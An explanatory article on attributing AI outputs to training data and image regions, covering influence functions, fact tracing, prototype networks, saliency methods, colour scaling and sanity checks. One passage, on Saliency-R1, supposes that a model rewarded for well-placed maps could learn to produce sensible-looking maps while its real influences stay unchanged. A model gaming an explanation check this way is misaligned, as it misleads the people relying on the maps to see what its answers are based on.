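Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output, or "as supporting evidence or citations" for it. The model may have learned the fact about the Space Needle from other pages that put it differently, which an exact search can't find. A document can also contain the matching words but reject the claim. The paper still suggests fact-checking as a use, which is reasonable if the reader uses the match only to find the document, then opens it, follows the link to the original web page and judges what it says, as with any other cited source.

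The method also needs the complete training data. A company could run it on its own model, but outsiders can't run it on a model whose training data is secret.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example were missing or had a different weight in training. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. It relies on the loss, a number that is high when a model predicts an example badly. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. If someone removes a training example, the estimated change in the loss on a new example is

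change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g_newᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

n is the number of training examples. The gradients g_new and g_train measure how quickly the loss changes on the new example and the removed example, respectively, as each parameter changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Where the loss curves sharply, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far, so removing one example matters less. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to an example rather than removing it.

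Suppose a model has a single parameter, the age it predicts for everyone. It learned from 100 people with an average age of 50, and its loss is the squared error, so it predicts 50. For a new person aged 60, the loss is 10², or 100. To estimate how removing a 90-year-old from the training data would change this loss, we use g_new = 2(50 − 60) = −20, g_train = 2(50 − 90) = −80 and H = 2. The formula gives (1/100) × (−20) × (−80) / 2 = 8. This is close to the actual change, since the average without the 90-year-old is 49.6, which raises the loss by 8.2. The positive sign means that including the 90-year-old improved the prediction for this person. For a classifier, removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, according to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020).

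Koh and Liang used the method to trace errors that they had deliberately caused. They took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and removed children until only four were left, three of whom had returned to hospital. They then trained a simple model on this data to predict who would return, and it misclassified many other children. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The cause was harder to see in the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 patient features had a larger weight than being a child.

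### Cost and error in large networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion billion entries. Researchers use simplified versions instead. They also need a gradient for every training example, and each gradient has one entry for every parameter. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the size of a single gradient at 62.4 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters.

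Even with unlimited computing power, the formula would not be exact. It assumes that training ends at the one best setting of the parameters. Neural networks have many good settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that for this reason influence estimates were often a poor match for the results of retraining. The estimates came much closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the model near its current parameters and predictions, and Bae and colleagues conclude that this is the effect influence functions accurately estimate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, adopt this interpretation for language models.

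That defence works for a developer looking for mislabelled examples, but it is weaker for a user who wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without a certain document. Repetition is also a problem here, as duplicate documents are for ablation. If thousands of training pages state a fact, even a perfect estimate gives each page a score near zero.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has made the estimates far more accurate in small settings. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards through every step of the training run instead of relying on the Hessian at the end. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 when they fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma-2B, a language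 model with two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. But tracing one prediction takes three to five times as much computation as the training run.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread this computation over many predictions, using 50 backward passes for 500 predictions instead of 500. The correlation between their estimates and the results of retraining fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for an image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.39 for a small language model.

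Heo and colleagues instead reduced storage by compressing each 62.4 GB gradient to about 116 KB, small enough to keep for future questions. Retraining a model of that size many times would take too much computation, so they compared their scores with uncompressed influence estimates. On GPT-2, which was small enough to retrain, the methods that agreed best with those estimates also tended to predict the results of retraining best. For the large models, though, the comparison can't detect errors that both sets of scores share. Checks by retraining take a lot of computation even in small studies. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which examines how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of GPU time for them.

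### Influential passages that don't state the fact

The training passages that an influence method ranks highest for a factual answer often don't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested such a method on a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. The method's compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. At least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts tested, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much as the keyword search's passages did.

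In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa". The top passage was about a different man, a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model guesses from associations between names and nationalities. A citation to a page about Shumye's death would have supported the answer but hidden the guess. The extra training step is an imperfect test because it measures what the finished model would learn from seeing the passage again, which may differ from what it learned the first time.

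Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used full retraining to test influence scores in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that a model knew only when it had seen those sentences, they checked whether influence scores would find those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

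The retraining also showed how hard it is to name the source of a fact. The model trained on all of Wikipedia answered correctly on roughly 660 of the facts tested, and the model trained without the matching sentences got only 261 of those wrong. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and the test was multiple choice, so some correct answers may have been guesses. Still, presenting one document as the origin of a fact would often overstate that document's role. The result also depends on the attribution method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that gives the answer they want about whose data mattered.

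### The nearest training images

For image classifiers, a simpler display shows training images that resemble the new one. Just before the network computes the class scores, it computes a list of numbers that serves as its internal representation of the image. The system stores this list for every training image and shows the images whose lists are closest to the new image's list. For a husky photographed on snow, it might show several wolves on snow. The user could then suspect that the background influenced the output, although the images don't show whether the snow, the fur or the pose made their lists similar.

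The training images most similar to an input are not necessarily the ones that influenced the prediction. Koh and Liang studied a classifier that separates dogs from fish, built on Google's Inception network. A picture of a dog was among the training images that most helped it recognize one photograph of a fish, because it helped the network learn the boundary between the two. In a simpler model for handwritten digits, some training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that another 7 was a 7. A display of close matches would probably leave out both kinds of image.

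An ordinary classifier also doesn't use the neighbours to compute the label, so it would give the same class scores without the other pictures' stored lists. Nearest examples may still be useful to people. In one experiment, saliency maps were no more helpful than nearest examples.

### "This looks like that"

Prototype classifiers make the comparison part of the computation. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in 2019 and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. The network learns about ten prototypes for each species. Each prototype is the internal representation of a small patch from a training image, such as a bird's striped head. For a new photograph, the network measures the distance d between each prototype and every patch of the picture, and converts it into a similarity:

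similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes each class score as a weighted sum of these similarities. The display puts the matching patch of the new photograph beside the training patch to suggest that the two look alike.

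The similarities determine the label, which is a reason to consider this display more faithful than a row of neighbours found afterwards. But the network compares numbers rather than the patches the user sees. A deep network computes the numbers for one patch from a much larger area of the photograph, so something outside the displayed patch may have produced the match.

A more basic objection is that two patches can be close in the network's representation without looking alike to a person. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed this on ProtoPNet by adding carefully designed noise to a photograph, which made the network match a prototype to an unrelated part of the bird. Ordinary JPEG compression could also distort the matches. Koh and Liang had already measured a similar gap in the Inception network. They altered training images too slightly for people to see, yet the images moved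 about as far in the network's representation as a typical image lies from the centre of its class. For each correct prediction they targeted, they altered one of the 1,800 training images in this way, and this flipped the prediction in 57% of cases.

A strange match can be a useful warning, like the highlighted snow in the wolf photograph, but only when the user can see that it is strange. If the network matched two striped heads because of compression marks, the user would see nothing wrong.

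Meike Nauta and colleagues have answered the objection in two other ways. In 2021 they proposed changing the colour, shape, texture or contrast of an image and measuring how much its similarity to the prototype falls. The display can then show, for example, that two patches match mainly because of their colour. In their later design, PIP-Net, they instead trained the network to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of the same patch. This should bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's judgement, but it doesn't make the shared feature a good reason for the label. A wolf classifier trained this way could still learn a prototype for snow, although a user would be more likely to recognize it.

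## How saliency maps are computed

Developers can make a saliency map for almost any image classifier they have already trained, whereas a prototype display needs a specially designed network. Some methods use the numbers inside the network. Others alter the image and record how the output changes, much as researchers remove a document to test a citation. The methods measure different things, so two correctly computed maps for the same photograph of a husky can highlight different parts of it.

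### The gradient of the class score

The early map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* uses the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel value in the picture. Close to the original photograph, I₀, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The method approximates the class score S(I) for image I as w·I + b, where w holds a weight for each pixel value and b is a constant. A small change to a pixel value with a large weight would move the score a lot. A colour pixel has three weights, one for each of its values, and its saliency is the largest absolute value among them. If the weights for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 0.7.

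The calculation requires access to the network's parameters but no comparison image. It is fast because a single backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A gradient map shows which pixels the score is most sensitive to, and these may not be the pixels that contributed most to it. Suppose the score is 3p + q, with pixel values p = 0.1 and q = 5. The gradient is 3 for p and 1 for q, although q contributes 5 of the total 5.3. Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value gives 0.3 and 5, which is closer to what most users want to know.

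Dropping the minus signs also makes a pixel that counts against "wolf" look the same as one that counts for it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) report in *Grad-CAM* that fine-grained maps of this kind barely change with the label. In their photograph of a cat and a dog, a variant called guided backpropagation highlighted nearly the same pixels for both labels.

### Integrated gradients

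The gradient can be zero even for a pixel that decided the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. We can think of x as the amount of snow in a picture and the output as the score for "wolf". At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the snow no importance, even though the output would be 0 without it.

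Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, usually a black one, and brightens it step by step until it becomes the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient over this path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, xᵢ is the pixel's value in the photograph, x′ᵢ is its value in the baseline, and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the snow example, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change of 2 gives 1, so the method attributes the whole rise in the output to the snow.

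The pixel scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. In practice, software adds up gradients at separate points along the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference. They recommend that developers check the total and use more points if it is off. This check can't show whether the method divided the total sensibly among the pixels.

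The map explains a difference from the baseline, so it depends on the developer's choice of baseline. A pixel that is black in the photograph matches a black baseline, so the formula gives it a score of zero. If a classifier recognizes a black dog by its dark coat, the darkest parts of the coat will score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an image of random noise would also work as a baseline, but that black may show edges more cleanly. They warn against choosing an image just because the classifier gives it a low score. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were used as the baseline, the map would include traces of the alteration.

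Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same map. DeepLIFT, a method from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), handles zero gradients by comparing the image with a reference, but it passes the difference back through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT gives different scores. This is a clear defect for a user who wants to know how the output depends on the image, but it matters less to a researcher studying how one particular network does its calculation.

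### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small patterns and combine them into larger ones. Each layer produces a set of feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The last of these layers tends to detect patterns as complex as parts of objects, and its feature maps still show roughly where those patterns are. Grad-CAM uses these maps to find the areas with patterns that raise the score for a given class.

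It first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every number in each feature map. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight, αₖ. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose the label is "wolf" and there are two feature maps, each 2 by 2 cells. The first detects snow and has a weight of 0.5. The second detects dog collars and has a weight of −0.3, because a collar lowers the score for "wolf".

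| Part of the picture | Snow map | Collar map | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom left contains strong evidence against "wolf" and the bottom right contains no evidence, but they look the same in the final map. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those values probably belong to other labels, and because keeping them sometimes made the map highlight more than the object. Users who want to see the evidence against a label can reverse the signs of the weights. In the example, this gives 1.5 for the bottom left and zero everywhere else, so only the collar stands out.

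Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals but no baseline image, and it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its main limitation is that its map is coarse. In VGG-16, the last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that the map can locate a cat without showing why the label is "tiger cat". They multiply the Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to bring out details such as stripes.

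Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. If a pattern raises the score at the top of the picture and lowers it by the same amount at the bottom, its average weight is zero and it disappears from the map.

### Covering patches

The most direct way to test whether part of an image affects a model's output is to cover that part. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

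This method, called occlusion, measures how much the output would fall if one patch were missing. An outsider can use it on any classifier that returns probabilities, since it doesn't require access to the network's parameters, but the classifier has to run many times. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel-wide square across 224-pixel-wide images in 8-pixel steps, which takes 441 runs per image if the square stays inside the picture.

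The size of the square affects the result. A small square may leave enough of a large object visible that the output hardly changes, while a large one can cover the object and its background together.

Covering part of a photograph with a grey square also adds sharp edges that the original lacked, and these can affect the classifier's label. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem with placing pieces of a photograph on a plain background, where the classifier may label an oval piece "balloon". *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) avoids grey patches by using another model to fill the gap with realistic content. The result then depends on what that model generates, since replacing a husky with snow is a different test from replacing it with grass.

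### Random masks

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many parts of the picture at once, in thousands of random combinations. The score of a pixel is the average output over the runs in which it was visible:

score of a pixel ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel) / (N · m)

Mᵢ is the i-th mask, which is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 where it is black. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the picture by the mask pixel by pixel, and f is the probability of the label. N is the number of masks, and m is the average visible share of the picture. Suppose four masks each show half the picture, and one pixel is visible in two of them, which give the label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The pixel's score is 1.6 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.8, the average of those two probabilities.

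Hiding each pixel independently would give far too many combinations to sample, and scattered pixel changes can distort a classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, where each cell has an even chance of being visible. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, smooth the edges between cells and shift the grid by a random distance. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that smoothing leaves some pixels partly dimmed, so a pixel's score is only approximately the average output when that pixel is visible.

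Like occlusion, RISE needs only the classifier's outputs, but Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. Even then, some maps were noisy, especially when a picture contained objects of different sizes. A pixel that has no effect scores roughly the average output over all the masks rather than zero, so only differences between pixels are informative.

In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but the map shows only where the evidence for "cow" was, not how the classifier came to treat it as evidence.

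### Fitting a simple model

The patches of snow in the wolf and husky experiment came from LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It greys out random sets of them, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a linear model to the results. ContextCite later applied the same idea to sentences. LIME chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

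Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w · z′)²

Here z is an altered picture and f(z) is the classifier's output for it. The list z′ has a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every grey one. The factor π(z) gives more weight to pictures that are closer to the original. LIME keeps a limited number of superpixels, ten in one of the paper's examples, and shows those with positive weights.

LIME gives each superpixel a weight that estimates how much it adds to the output in pictures similar to this one. It needs no access to the network's internals. The original LIME software divides a picture into 50 superpixels and uses 1,000 altered versions by default. In 2016, explaining one output of Google's Inception network with LIME took about ten minutes.

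LIME can't distinguish anything smaller than a superpixel. Quick-Shift, its default method for dividing the picture, groups pixels by local features such as colour, as *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) explains. It could put a white husky's fur in the same superpixel as the snow behind it, and the map couldn't show which mattered. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise and partly hidden objects also disrupt the division. It lets users draw the regions themselves, but can then test only the regions they thought of. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same step for images of documents, where the natural units are words and blocks of text rather than areas of one colour.

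Some labels don't depend on any particular region of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of a few superpixels can't explain the label. A linear model may also fit badly if the effect of one superpixel depends on another. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered pictures and showing the result to the user, which would be a useful warning next to any map of this kind.

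### Two equal cues

Suppose a classifier scores the left and right sides of a picture for snow and returns the higher score. In a photograph with a patch of snow on each side, both scores are 1. The output is 1 if either patch is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Covering either patch alone changes nothing, so an occlusion map is blank even though the output depends entirely on snow. Citations have the same problem when two documents state the same fact.

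Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, split the credit between the patches, as they did between the two documents. The left patch adds 1 to the output if someone uncovers it first and 0 if someone uncovers it second, so its average over the two orders is

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and the right patch gets the same. The table compares this with other methods. It also includes a background patch that has no effect on the output, and it assumes that RISE uses simple masks that show half the picture.

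| Method | Each snow patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one patch at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Uncover one patch at a time on a blank image | 1 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME, with all altered pictures weighted equally | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 |

Uncovering one patch at a time gives the two snow patches a total credit of 2 for an output of 1. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which analyses the same case for investment returns, describes this as allocating too much. RISE gives the background 0.75 because three quarters of the masks leave at least one snow patch visible. LIME's result depends on its settings. If each hidden snow patch halves the weight of an altered picture, and the linear model includes a constant, each snow patch gets 0.33.

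Gradient-based methods are unstable here. When the two patches are exactly equal, the gradient is undefined and the software has to break the tie. If the left value were 1.001, a gradient map and integrated gradients from a black baseline would both attribute the whole output to the left patch.

Which of these numbers is best depends on what the user wants to know. The zero from occlusion is the better guide to whether the left patch was necessary, but it would mislead a user who wants to know whether the classifier relies on snow at all. The Shapley values are more informative for that question. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses a calculation like the one above to argue that Shapley values can't detect redundancy, because a fully redundant contributor still gets half the credit. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing which features to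 keep in a model. A feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still have a positive Shapley value.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a network that returns the smaller of two values, 1 and 3. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, assigns all the credit for the output to the first value, since it alone sets the minimum. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both values are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

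*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) popularized Shapley values for explaining AI models under the name SHAP. Its main argument is a mathematical proof that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three properties it requires. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) summarizes these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model raises the feature's contribution or leaves it the same.

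These properties don't guarantee that the ranking is useful. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) looks for sets of features that fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. It argues that Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant by this standard above a relevant one, which could lead people to examine the wrong part of the input.

Computing Shapley values requires only the classifier's outputs and some way of hiding patches. Exact values require running the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden patches, and a picture with 50 patches has about a million billion combinations, so software estimates the values instead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several ways to do this, including sampling some of the combinations and fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Many of the combinations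 look unlike any photograph in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the results.

### Why this label and not that one

A map for "wolf" normally shows what raised the score for "wolf". A user looking at a misclassified husky probably wants to know why the label was "wolf" rather than "husky". The two maps can be quite different. Suppose two parts of the photograph add the following amounts to the class scores:

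| Part of the picture | Adds to "wolf" | Adds to "husky" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

A saliency map for "wolf" alone would be brightest on the animal's head and would look reassuring. A contrastive map, which explains the difference between the "wolf" score and the other class's score, would highlight only the snow.

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) classify maps by the user's question. They distinguish questions about a single label ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and questions about a specific label from those about a group ("Why dog?"). These distinctions can be combined. For a photograph of a sports car, they made one map for "sports car", one contrasting it with "convertible", and one contrasting it with other cars in general.

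Some researchers argue that a saliency map is ambiguous unless the user knows which question it addresses. Highlighted fur might help explain why a model classified a dog as a husky and not a Shih Tzu, but it does little to explain why the model classified the animal as a dog and not a cat.

Developers can turn many existing methods into contrastive ones by replacing the class score with the difference between two class scores. For a gradient map this takes no extra time, because one backward pass can start from the difference. Elisha and colleagues used contrastive versions of Grad-CAM and SHAP. The user still has to choose a sensible second class, since comparing "wolf" with "teapot" would mostly show what makes the picture an animal.

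Maps based on probabilities are partly contrastive, even if not designed to be, because raising one label's probability lowers the others. If covering a patch of the cat photograph in the Stanford lecture lowered the "car" score from 5.1 to 3.1 and left the other scores unchanged, the probability of "cat" would rise from 0.13 to 0.52. An occlusion map based on probabilities would mark that patch as evidence against "cat", while one based on the "cat" score would leave it blank. RISE and LIME use probabilities, so their maps mix evidence for a label with evidence against other labels.

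### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token, like a word in a sentence. Methods that alter the image still work, since they need only the model's outputs. Grad-CAM is harder to apply because each token can take in information from every other patch from the first layer onwards. By the last layer, the token that started as the husky's ear may contain much information about the snow.

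Attention rollout combines the network's attention weights across layers. Suppose the final token places 70% of its attention weight on token A and 30% on token B. In the layer before, A places 90% on the first image patch and 10% on the second, while B places 20% on the first and 80% on the second. In a simplified calculation, the first patch gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the second gets 0.31.

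This calculation uses no class score, so it produces the same map for "wolf" and "husky". Attention is also only one route by which information moves through a network, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out about an earlier type of model. A newer method, Transformer Attribution, combines attention with scores it passes back from a particular label, so it produces a separate map for each label.

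Elisha and colleagues compared five saliency methods on vision transformers. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network, scored highest, and an adaptation of Grad-CAM scored lowest. Three of the four people who ran the comparison had helped develop the top-scoring method, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Models that handle images and text

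A model that describes a picture or answers questions about it writes a series of tokens rather than a single label, and each token can have its own map. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an early system of this kind, asking it what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. RISE can produce a map for any word in a caption by using that word's probability, given the picture and the words before it.

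Running a large model thousands of times per picture takes a lot of computation. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses numbers that the model already computes while writing. At every layer, attention passes some information from each image patch to the next token. The method measures how much this information directly raises the score of the token that the model writes, adds up the amounts over all layers, and sets negative totals to zero. This produces a map for each token without extra runs.

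The shortcut leaves out indirect effects, such as information that passes from a patch to an earlier word and then to the answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that slower methods may be more faithful. In their tests on a small model, their maps generally identified influential pixels better than Grad-CAM and attention rollout, although other methods did better on some measures.

Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To trace the picture's influence through that reasoning, Gong and colleagues multiply two sets of attention weights, one linking the image patches to the reasoning and one linking the reasoning to the answer. Suppose the answer gives a weight of 0.6 to the word "dog" in the reasoning and 0.1 to the word "outside", and these words give weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to one patch. That patch scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32. The map deliberately leaves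 out anything the answer took directly from the picture, so it can't show the picture's whole influence.

The maps are then used to train the model. People had drawn boxes around the relevant part of each training picture, and the model received a higher reward when more of its map fell inside the box. This may well teach a model to use the right part of a picture. But it also gives users weaker evidence of what an answer was based on, because a model might learn to produce sensible-looking maps while some other influences on its answers stay the same.

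A map of the image also leaves out the influence of text. A model can often predict a word from the sentence so far, and Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models tend to rely too much on text and too little on the image. The map for a word predicted this way may contain only tiny values, but the user won't know this if the software stretches those values to fill the colour scale.

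### From scores to colours

Every method produces a grid of numbers, which software turns into a picture. If the grid is coarse, such as Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 cells, the software first enlarges it to the size of the photograph, usually by blending neighbouring values, which produces smooth blobs. If a blob seems to follow the outline of a husky's ear, the blending may have created that shape, because the original grid had only one value for each square of 16 by 16 pixels.

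The software then typically rescales the values so that the highest becomes 1. The values of 2.0 and 0.4 in the Grad-CAM example above become 1 and 0.2. A map with values of 0.02 and 0.004 would look identical after rescaling, although its evidence for the label is a hundred times weaker, so a user comparing the maps for two labels can't tell from their brightness which label had more support.

Designers can also cut off the ends of the scale. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) describe this with two limits in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*. Values below the lower limit get the darkest colour, values above the upper limit get the brightest, and the colours in between change evenly. With limits of 0.2 and 0.7, for example, a value of 0.45 gets the middle colour, and values of 0.75 and 1 look the same. If the two limits are equal, the map becomes a mask that shows only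 which areas lie above that limit.

Colours have no fixed meaning across saliency maps. In one figure, Selvaraju and colleagues used red for strong evidence in their Grad-CAM maps and blue for strong evidence in the occlusion maps beside them. Sundararajan and colleagues coloured positive scores green and negative scores red on a retinal scan. The positive scores appeared around the edges of lesions and the negative scores inside them. A scale that showed only the size of each score would hide this difference.

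Zhao and colleagues tested how such choices affect what people see. They showed 90 participants a series of photographs, each with nine versions of the same Grad-CAM map that differed only in their limits or thresholds. A third of the participants saw heat maps, a third saw contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a third saw masks. For each photograph, participants picked every version they thought captured the object well.

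People accepted more versions of a map when it overlapped more with the object, and this number rose about twice as fast for heat maps and contours as for masks. In one example, a participant accepted six heat maps of a polar bear, but another accepted only three masks made from the same scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the person with the heat maps could ignore the dimmer areas around the bear, while a mask gives every area above the threshold the same weight.

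People also accepted more maps that spilled over the object's edges than maps that covered only part of the object, an average of 3.6 of the nine versions compared with 2.4. This preference could be a problem for the wolf classifier, because people might accept a map that covers both the animal and the snow as a good map of the animal.

The researchers chose maps that matched the object imperfectly, so the effects are probably smaller for clear cases. Participants also saw nine versions side by side, while users of a real product normally see one. They judged only whether the map matched the object, not whether the classifier was right. When a map covered too much, participants who saw contours or masks preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the highlighted area. A designer could therefore make a map seem to match the object better by moving a slider, without changing the classifier or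 its scores.

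## Whether a saliency map reflects the classifier

Judging directly whether a saliency map is faithful requires knowing what the classifier used. Ribeiro and colleagues knew this about their wolf and husky classifier, but for most classifiers researchers have to test maps indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, or remove the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes. Loercher (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, warns that such measures often rely on intuition, as saliency methods do, and may be unreliable.

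### Replacing the learned weights

Replacing a network's weights (its learned parameters) with random numbers destroys its ability to classify images, so a faithful saliency map should change too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a test. The paper illustrates it with a model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model's gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. If a method's map stays the same when the weights change, the method can't help anyone find out what the network learned or why it makes mistakes.

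"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3, a Google image classifier, in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output down to the first layer. After each step, it compared the new saliency map with the original. The measures included rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches.

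Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed too.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several steps of randomization. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because one factor in each score, the pixel's difference from the baseline, comes from the picture rather than the network.

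In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the integrated gradients maps changed mainly in their signs and still showed the digit or item of clothing in the image, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for maps of a working classifier.

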